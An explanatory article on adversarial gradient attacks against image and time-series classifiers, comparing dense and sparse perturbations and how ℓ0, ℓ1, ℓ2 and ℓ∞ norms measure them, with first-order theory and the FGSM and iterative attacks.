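# Dense and Sparse Gradient Attacks on Image and Time-Series Classifiers, and How Their Distortion Is Measured

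## Classifiers, gradients and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The perturbation, δ, is the array of numbers added to the input. Much of the research concerns images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall cases from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the human eye could not tell the altered picture from the original. Classifiers of time series, which are ordered measurements such as a heart trace or electricity meter readings, have the same weakness. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, added a small perturbation to the spectrograph of a Robusta coffee sample. A network that had classified the sample correctly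 then labelled it Arabica, the more valuable bean.

An attacker who can see inside the network can calculate such a perturbation and choose how to spread it. Each number in the input is a coordinate, meaning one colour channel of one pixel or one channel of a series at one time step. A dense attack may change every coordinate, usually by a little, while a sparse attack changes only a few pixels or time steps, usually by a lot. Comparing the two requires an agreed measure of size, but the common measures can rank the same two perturbations differently.

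### From class scores to the input gradient

A neural classifier takes an array of numbers, outputs one score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, which is 1.0 in this example if the first class is the true one. An attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

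A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's output is with a single number, which is larger for worse answers. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the second class were the true one, the loss would be 1.42.

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which requires knowing how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes this with the chain rule, multiplying derivatives layer by layer from the loss backward. An attacker uses the same method but holds the weights fixed, treats the input as the variable, and continues the backward pass through the first layer to the input. The result is the input gradient, which has one entry for each input coordinate. An entry of 0.8 means that raising that coordinate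 by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008, and an entry of −0.8 means that lowering it by 0.01 has the same effect.

For a network with a single layer the whole calculation fits on one line. If the scores are Wx, where W is the weight matrix and x the input, then

∇ₓL = Wᵀ(p − e),

where p is the vector of probabilities and e has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. In the example p − e is about (−0.34, 0.24, 0.10), so moving along the gradient lowers the true class's score relative to its rivals. A deeper network only adds more factors to the product. The price is one forward and one backward pass, for a series just as for an image. The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it, though, which is why stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each.

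### Who can read the gradients

All of this requires the model's weights, which are available to its developer and, if the developer publishes the model, to anyone who downloads it. An attack computed with this access is called a white-box attack. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who know the model and its parameters but not the training data. Most of the literature uses the looser sense of "white-box", because gradient attacks need only the weights and architecture.

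Few real attackers have this much access. In black-box attacks, which NIST calls the most practical kind, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Evaluators assume white-box access because they want to test the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should not count on the method staying secret. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing also became so widespread because new models and defences were habitually released openly.

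### Two forms of the attack problem

An attacker can fix the size of the change and ask for the most damage, or fix the damage and ask for the smallest change. In symbols, with y the true class and ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation, a fixed-budget attack tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the distortion budget, the largest size the rules allow. A minimum-norm attack tries to

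minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong.

For images, both families of attack must also keep x + δ a valid image. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe the two families as striking different balances between a small perturbation and a confident error, since a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation.

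Solving the minimum-norm problem for an image also shows which fixed budgets admit an error. If the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier has size 0.3, then every budget from 0.3 upwards admits an error and no smaller budget does. A fixed-budget attack, by contrast, has to start again for each new ε. But nobody can solve the minimum-norm problem exactly for a typical deep network. In the preprint *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that current solvers return only an upper bound on the true minimum, and that the bound for the same input can vary with the solver and its settings.

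The loss also doesn't always determine whether a prediction is wrong. With three classes, a cross-entropy above ln 3 (about 1.10) means the true class has a probability below one third, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. A cross-entropy below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the true class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. Between those values the prediction can be right or wrong, so some attacks optimize the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

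An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. The algorithms differ only slightly. In the iterative attack that *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses, the untargeted version steps up the gradient of the loss for the true class, and the targeted version steps down the gradient of the loss for the chosen class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest targeted perturbation is always at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that targeted perturbations are typically larger. Which goal matters depends on the setting. For example, a fraudulent coffee dealer gains when Robusta is classified as Arabica, but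 not when Arabica is classified as Robusta. Scionis and colleagues also use targeting only to guide the search, steering the attack towards one class but accepting any misclassification found along the way.

Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the classifier to be correct on the original input, while some require only that its prediction change. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues require only a change. Their definition compares the new prediction with the original one, and they computed their attacks without the test labels. If the network misclassified the original input, such an attack can change the prediction to the correct one.

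### Four sizes for one perturbation

Nearly all the work discussed here measures the size of δ by ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The table lists all four for a perturbation that changes only two of its four coordinates, and for one that spreads the change evenly.

| Size | How to compute it | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | δ = (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
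| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 size, but the concentrated one is larger in ℓ∞ and the even one is larger in ℓ0 and ℓ1. These differences grow with the number of coordinates. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 coordinates. Changing every coordinate by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1.73. In ℓ1 the dense change is about 96 and the one-pixel change is 3, but in ℓ∞ the one-pixel change is about 32 times as large as the dense one.

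The ℓ0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves it unchanged. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget can therefore make each change bigger without using more of the budget. Scionis and colleagues group ℓ1 with ℓ0 as a measure for sparse perturbations, but Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, warn that an ℓ1 budget does not guarantee sparsity, and cite ℓ1 attacks that fool models with perturbations that are not sparse. Each norm favours a different shape of perturbation, which the next section derives.

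None of the four shows whether a change alters the input's meaning or whether a person would notice it. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets "highly limited" as a representation of real threats, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Pixels, channels and time steps

An ℓ0 figure depends on whether the author counts pixels or individual channel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels has changed. Zhong and Liu follow the same rule. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, let their attacks change each channel value separately and count each changed value, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change instead of 1,024 pixels.

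A budget of 24 lets the attacker alter up to 72 channel values under the pixel rule, three in each of 24 pixels, but only 24 values under the channel rule. Those 24 values could lie in anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels. Any perturbation that the channel rule permits is also allowed under the pixel rule with the same budget, so a higher success rate at "k = 24" may reflect only the more generous rule. Dividing by three does not make the budgets comparable, because the channel rule gives the attacker no incentive to change all three channels of a pixel.

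In a series with one channel, the number of altered time steps equals the number of altered coordinates. With several channels, the two counts can differ. The UEA archive, a public collection of 30 multichannel datasets, has between 2 and 1,345 channels per dataset, according to *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024), so altering one time step can change as many as 1,345 coordinates. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate, so it is the same however the coordinates are grouped.

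### How a series differs from an image

Digital images often store 8 bits per value, which gives 256 levels, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. Adjacent levels then differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. The range limits the attacker, since a mid-grey value of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5 in either direction and a black pixel can only get lighter. Limiting the number of pixels an attack can change therefore also limits the total change to the image, because the range caps the change to each pixel.

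Most time series have no such range. The iterative attack of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues clips each value to within ε of the original series and applies no other limit. A sparse attack that limited only the number of time steps changed could insert a spike of any height, so it needs a second limit. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of forecasting models, caps both the share of time steps that may change and the size of the change at each step, and it scales the second cap by the variance of the series. This scaling is odd because recording the same signal in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the values by 100 but the variance, and therefore the permitted change, by 10,000. Scaling by the standard deviation would keep the permitted change proportional to the signal.

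Researchers often avoid the question of units by z-normalising each series, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation to give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The UCR archive, a public collection of 128 series datasets from the University of California, Riverside, is mostly in this form. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that the first 85 datasets are z-normalised and some of the 43 newer ones are raw. The size of the change that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows therefore depends on the data. It is a tenth of a standard deviation on a z-normalised series, about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white on an image, and negligible on a raw electricity reading in hundreds of watts. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose 0.1 "heuristically", following earlier image papers. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial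 Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) also uses 0.1 for the UCR archive, while the attacks in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) have a budget of 0.25.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether the classifier's software normalises the series again after the attack. If it does, adding 0.1 to every time step has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. But if the attacker adds 5 to a single point whose value was 0 in a z-normalised series of 24 points, the standard deviation rises to about 1.41, and renormalising shrinks every other point's deviation from the mean by about 29 per cent. The network then receives a series in which nearly every time step has changed, although the attacker changed only one.

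Time-series datasets differ more in length than the usual image benchmarks do in image size. Series in the UCR dataset ItalyPowerDemand have 24 points, those in Coffee have 286, and those in CinCECGTorso, a set of heart recordings, have 1,639. Changing five time steps alters about a fifth of an ItalyPowerDemand series but only 0.3 per cent of a CinCECGTorso series. A dense attack at ε = 0.1 can reach an ℓ1 size of 2.4 on ItalyPowerDemand and 164 on CinCECGTorso.

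People mostly look at a series as a curve, where a lone extreme value stands out as a spike. Extreme values can also stand out in images. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which their attack changed only 0.04 per cent of the pixels, and the changed pixels are plainly visible. *SWAP* (2023), which proposes an attack on series classifiers, overstates how well extreme values can hide among an image's pixels when it contrasts images with series.

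### Success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and an attack within the budget turns 630 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong, 630 out of 900, or 70 per cent. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, 270 out of 1,000, or 27 per cent. The two percentages do not add up to 100 because the 100 inputs that were wrong before the attack are included in the total for robust accuracy but not in the total for the success rate. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate.

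Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of 38 per cent if 60 per cent of attacks on its correctly classified inputs succeed. Another, with 60 per cent ordinary accuracy, has a robust accuracy of 36 per cent if only 40 per cent of such attacks succeed. The second classifier looks more robust by success rate but slightly less robust by robust accuracy.

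Some papers define the success rate over all inputs instead. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, does so and takes robust accuracy as one minus that rate, so an input that was already misclassified counts as a success with a perturbation of size zero. The example above would then yield 73 per cent instead of 70. The difference matters little unless the classifier is inaccurate. On the UCR dataset DiatomSizeReduction, the network of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had an accuracy of 30 per cent before any attack, so a success rate over all inputs would start at 70 per cent with no perturbation.

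Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. When an attack fails on an input, a successful perturbation may still exist within the budget, and Scionis and colleagues stress that high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Each measurement applies to one budget in one norm. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve that the benchmark studies use.

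## What first-order theory predicts for each kind of budget

If the margin were a linear function of the input, an attacker could work out the best perturbation for any budget exactly. No deep network is linear, but close to the original input the linear approximation is often good. Let g be the gradient of the margin with its signs reversed, so that a positive entry means that raising the coordinate lowers the margin. A perturbation δ of an input with d coordinates then lowers the margin by about

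g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The attacker's task is to make this sum as large as the budget allows. The theory is called first-order because it ignores all curvature.

### The best perturbation under each norm

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each coordinate move by up to ε, independently of the others. The attacker should therefore move every coordinate by the full ε, up where g is positive and down where it is negative. This sign step, ε·sign(g), lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

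An ℓ1 budget ε limits the total absolute change across all coordinates. One unit of change on coordinate i can lower the margin by |gᵢ|, so the best attack puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|, which lowers the margin by ε‖g‖∞.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the sum is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only when δ is proportional to g. The best perturbation is therefore εg/‖g‖₂, and the fall is ε‖g‖₂. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* applies the same inequality to an attack on one segment of a series. The best such perturbation is proportional to the gradient inside the segment and zero outside it.

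Under an ℓ0 budget of k, a best perturbation exists only if the size of each change is also limited to some c. The attacker then changes the k coordinates with the largest absolute gradient entries by c each, which lowers the margin by c times the sum of those absolute entries. If the budget counts pixels, the attacker ranks them by the sum of the absolute gradient entries across each pixel's three channels.

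For the three true norms, the fall is the budget multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) states this rule for the loss, and the same algebra applies to the margin.

Between ℓ1 and ℓ2, the shape of the best perturbation varies gradually with p. Each coordinate changes in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1. At p = 1.5 it is 2, so a coordinate with twice the gradient gets four times the change. As p approaches 1, the perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest gradient. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) explore this range in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, using an attack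 that solves the linear problem again at every step.

The same rule gives a first estimate for the minimum-norm problem. The size of the smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero is about the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

### One gradient, three comparisons

For an input with four coordinates and g = (4, 2, 1, 1), the table shows how much three perturbations lower the margin when they have the same peak change, the same ℓ1 size or the same ℓ2 size.

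| Same for all three | Sign step | Largest coordinate only | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak change of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| ℓ1 size of 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 size of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The sign step changes all four coordinates by 0.1 in every row, so it has a peak of 0.1, an ℓ1 size of 0.4 and an ℓ2 size of 0.2. The one-coordinate change is 0.1 when the two attacks have equal peaks, 0.4 when they have equal ℓ1 sizes and 0.2 when they have equal ℓ2 sizes. The dense attack is twice as strong as the sparse one at equal peak but half as strong at equal ℓ1 size. A claim that one kind of attack is stronger therefore means little unless its author says which norm was the same for both.

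The two steps tie at equal ℓ2 size only because of the numbers in this example. In general, the sign step works better than changing a single coordinate at that size if the largest absolute gradient entry is less than √d times the average absolute entry, where d is the number of coordinates. With four coordinates the threshold is 2, which is exactly the ratio in this example. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, the threshold is about 55, so changing a single coordinate works better only if the gradient is extremely uneven.

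A perturbation between the two extremes can lower the margin more than either. If the attacker changes the two coordinates with the largest gradient entries by 0.141 each, the ℓ2 size is again 0.2 and the margin falls by 0.85. Following the gradient's direction within those two coordinates lowers it by 0.89, which is only about 5 per cent less than the largest possible reduction, even though half the input is unchanged.

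*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks* includes a proof that the gradient direction raises the loss more than the sign step at equal ℓ2 size. This is correct to first order, except that the two tie when all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. Two of its other theorems are weaker. One states that the sign step always contains more of the slow, flat components that people notice in a curve. This holds while the gradient keeps one sign, because the sign step is then flat, but it fails for g = (4, 2, −1, −1), where the sign step averages zero and the gradient direction does not. The other states that an attack on a shapelet, the segment that best separates the classes, beats an attack of equal ℓ2 size elsewhere. Its proof assumes that the true class has a higher probability after the shapelet attack than after the other attack, which would mean a lower loss and contradict the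 conclusion. In the linear model, the shapelet is the better target only if the gradient's ℓ2 norm is larger there, which has to be measured on the network.

### Limits on a single coordinate

The one-coordinate attack must change its coordinate by 0.4 to lower the margin by 1.6. If no coordinate may change by more than 0.25, the attacker changes the first by 0.25 and the second by the remaining 0.15, and the margin falls by 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3. For any such cap, the best strategy is greedy, changing each coordinate as much as the cap allows, in decreasing order of gradient size, until the budget runs out. As the cap tightens, the best ℓ1 perturbation spreads over more coordinates, and at a cap of 0.1 it is the sign step.

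In principle, a cap can never help the attacker. In the preprint *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) point out that every perturbation that satisfies a tight cap also satisfies a looser one. If an attack's measured success rises when the cap tightens, they attribute the rise to the search's failure to find the better perturbations that the looser cap allowed.

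In images, the pixel range sets such limits as well. If the coordinate with the gradient entry of 4 already has the value 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 gives a first-order increase of 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0 instead of 1.6. Duhme and colleagues include these limits in the linear problem. Choosing the best perturbation first and clipping it afterwards would leave 0.3 of the budget unused.

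### A spike and a sign step in a time series

A z-normalised series has no such range, but its fixed variance makes it easy to say how large a perturbation is relative to the signal. The signal-to-distortion ratio compares their energies, meaning their sums of squares, on a logarithmic scale:

SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²) decibels.

Every 10 decibels (dB) in the ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy is a factor of ten, and a higher ratio means a smaller perturbation. A z-normalised series of T points has an energy of T. A sign step of 0.1 has an energy of 0.01T, or 1 per cent of the signal's, so the ratio is 20 dB at any length. A step of 0.25 gives 12 dB.

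If the same energy is concentrated in a single point, the spike must be 0.1√T standard deviations high, which is 0.49 for T = 24, 2.0 for T = 400 and 4.0 for the 1,639 points of a CinCECGTorso recording. All three perturbations have a ratio of 20 dB, although the first could look like ordinary variation and the last would be hard to miss in most series. If the attacker instead limits the spike to the sign step's height of 0.1, its energy is negligible, and the ratio rises to 46 dB for T = 400.

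In the linear model, the sign step lowers the margin by 0.1‖g‖₁, and the spike of equal energy lowers it by 0.1√T‖g‖∞. The spike lowers the margin more if the largest absolute gradient entry is more than √T times the average absolute entry, which is about 4.9 times at T = 24 and 20 times at T = 400.

Decibel figures are comparable only if the signals were centred. For a mains voltage that averages 230 volts with a standard deviation of 2 volts, adding 2 volts to every reading gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 41 dB, because most of the signal's energy is in its constant level. Subtracting that level from the signal first lowers the ratio to 0 dB, because the perturbation then has as much energy as the signal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the plain ratio of ℓ2 sizes, ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂, which equals 10 when the decibel figure is 20.

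### Why vulnerability should grow with input size

A sign step adds up small contributions from every coordinate, so we might expect larger inputs to be easier to attack. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues predicted from a linear model that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the input dimension d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because the typical weight shrinks as a neuron gets more inputs.

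Networks start training from random weights, scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. A neuron with T inputs gets weights of typical size 1/√T. Suppose each weight is exactly +1/√T or −1/√T and the input is a z-normalised series of T points. The neuron's output is then typically about 1 in size. A sign step of 0.1 shifts it by T × 0.1/√T = 0.1√T, which is 0.49 for 24 points and 2.0 for 400. Random noise of the same amplitude shifts it by only about 0.1 at either length, because the contributions mostly cancel.

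In a deep network, the gradient of an output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. If the weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms cancel on average, so the expected square of the gradient is the number of paths times the average squared contribution of a path. Widening a layer adds paths but shrinks the weights, and these effects cancel exactly. The expected square is therefore 1/d at any depth and width, so each gradient entry has a typical size of 1/√d, as it does for one neuron.

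The proof requires several assumptions:

- Every neuron is a ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, and it blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and those on connections leaving the same neuron or input coordinate are uncorrelated.
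- Every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks apart from the image's edges.

These assumptions describe a network before training. They do not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers. Averaging layers also violate these assumptions, which makes the gradients smaller.

The √d law also depends on how the budget scales with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the typical change per coordinate constant, so their ℓ2 budget grows like √d and their ℓ1 budget like d. If the ℓ2 budget is fixed instead, the shift in the output doesn't grow with input size, and if the ℓ1 budget is fixed, the shift shrinks because the individual gradient entries get smaller. For sparse attacks that limit the change to each coordinate, altering k coordinates shifts the output roughly in proportion to k/√d. Changing five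 pixels should therefore shift the output less in a large image than in a small one, while changing a fixed percentage of the pixels should shift it more.

To test whether the law holds for trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained a separate network for each size with the same number of parameters. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while ordinary accuracy did not depend on size. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. For time series, the law implies that a sign step of fixed height should succeed less often on short series, which matches the results of the archive-wide experiments.

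Later proofs go beyond this average-case argument or cover trained networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, for most random networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 size around ‖x‖₂/√d, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. For a z-normalised series of length T, ‖x‖₂ is √T, so this size stays roughly constant as the series gets longer, while the signal's energy grows.

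*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) reports that random networks of constant depth behave almost like random linear functions and so share their vulnerability to adversarial examples. If the depth instead grows as a power of the input dimension, the function becomes almost constant and adversarial examples become unlikely. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends the vulnerability result to trained networks whose weights have stayed close to their starting values. If such a network is wide, but not exponentially wide, a single gradient step on the input is enough to change the prediction.

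Training may also leave the initial weights unchanged in directions an attacker can use. Plain gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so if the inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that networks trained on such data have large gradients in those perpendicular directions, and that these gradients grow with the number of such directions. This is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' observation that their trained networks had larger gradients on test images than on training images, with a gap that grew like √d.

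### Is the data to blame, or the classifier?

A different theory derives the danger from geometry and applies to any classifier at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube with one dimension per coordinate. In high dimensions, almost all of the cube lies within a short distance of any region that fills half of it. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, most of the cube is therefore close to a point where the classifier gives another answer. With the correction that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* makes to the formula, the share of a class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

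1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. For images of pure uniform noise U is 1, and a distance of 1 already gives 99 per cent. In a CIFAR-sized image that distance is an average change of only 0.018 per coordinate.

They also prove a sparse version, in which the share is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n) when the attacker may alter k of n coordinates. Altering 111 of the 3,072 values would be enough for 96 per cent of CIFAR-sized noise images. The number of coordinates needed grows like √n, as in the linear model.

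Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to the geometric theory because real images are very different from uniform noise. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so as resolution rises, the images of a class fill a smaller part of the cube and U grows very large. They argue that higher resolution should help a good classifier, so the fault lies with the networks.

The measurements support their objection. The 2026 preprint on input dimensionality estimated the volume that each image class occupies, after enlarging the classes with altered copies of the pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the volume was about e^(−0.8n), where n is the number of coordinates. With a U that large, the formula above guarantees nothing until the typical change per coordinate reaches half of the range from black to white, or almost the entire range at 96 × 96 pixels. *Empirically Measuring Concentration*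 (2019), which estimated the geometric effect from samples of real datasets, likewise concludes that this effect is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves do not attribute adversarial vulnerability to dimension. They enlarged the handwritten digit images in MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers became much easier to fool on the larger images. The best possible classifier, however, is no easier to fool, because it can average each block and then classify the small image. Averaging shrinks the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by at least a factor of b, and copying pixels enlarges the image's own ℓ2 size by the same factor b. Adversarially trained classifiers came close to this ideal, with the tolerated perturbation roughly doubling each time the image's side doubled.

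Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images. The two have almost the same number of coordinates, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that image complexity matters more than dimension. That conclusion is compatible with the √d law, which concerns networks produced by ordinary training, not the best possible classifier.

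Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so enlarged images are a poor test of real high resolution. The 2026 preprint instead starts from large images and shrinks them. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed 90 per cent of the time fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images. Both factors compare the most robust network at each resolution, and for the generated images the most robust network at 64 pixels was not the same as at 400.

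If the √d law held exactly, the factor would be 39, the ratio of the pixel counts. For individual undefended networks, it ranged from about 6.5 to 28 on the food photographs and from about 8 to 132 on the generated images. The effect is in the direction the law predicts, but its size does not follow the law closely. The paper does not establish whether the cause is geometry or the architecture of the networks.

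### What a linear model cannot show

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer good evidence for the linear approximation, but only at small budgets. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, and training against one-step attacks gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against iterative ones. The perturbations in that experiment were at most 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common 8/255 budget, and those in the enlarged-image experiment were at most 0.08 per cent.

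A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, and a larger change to the input switches more of them. Sparse attacks make the largest changes to individual coordinates, so the first-order approximation is least reliable for them. Experiments with whole-pixel changes have measured how badly it can fail. The gradient can also misrank coordinates. For example, if a score depends on two coordinates only through their product and both are zero, its gradient in each is zero because changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both can alter the prediction.

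The margin has a kink wherever the runner-up class changes. Suppose one rival class trails the true class by 1.0, and the gradient of that gap has an ℓ1 norm of 8, while a second rival trails by 1.5 with a norm of 16. A sign step reaches the first rival at ε = 0.125 and the second at about 0.094. An attacker who follows the gradient of the margin at the starting point therefore targets the first rival, even though the second can be reached with a smaller step.

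A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example is near, as *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* acknowledges. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten multiplies both the margin and its gradient by ten but leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss can be misleading in a similar way. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise partway through training while the error rate kept falling.

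A classifier with a gradient of zero can still be vulnerable. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are a misleading guide to them, so the dual norm badly understates the danger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that their theory covers only differentiable classifiers, but they note that other researchers had already broken the leading gradient-masking defences by attacking a differentiable approximation of the network.

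## Experiments with dense attacks on images

The standard dense attacks on images repeat either the sign step, for an ℓ∞ budget, or the step along the gradient, for an ℓ2 budget. Between 2014 and 2020 researchers changed the number of steps, the starting point, the step size and the loss that the attack maximizes. Each change exposed classifier errors that earlier attacks had missed, so a robust accuracy from those years means little unless the attack is named.

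### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the sign step into an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Earlier work had run a constrained optimizer on every image, which was too slow to produce training data in bulk. FGSM needs only one backward pass per image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

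FGSM is exact on a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A convolutional network misclassified 87 per cent of the altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

These budgets are large by later standards. The MNIST budget is about eight times 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with later ones because the images were rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

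### The basic iterative method

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which is accurate only nearby. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))), starting from x⁰ = x.

Clip moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps every coordinate within the pixel range. On the 0–255 scale, they used α = 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. The iterative attack that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran on time series has the same form.

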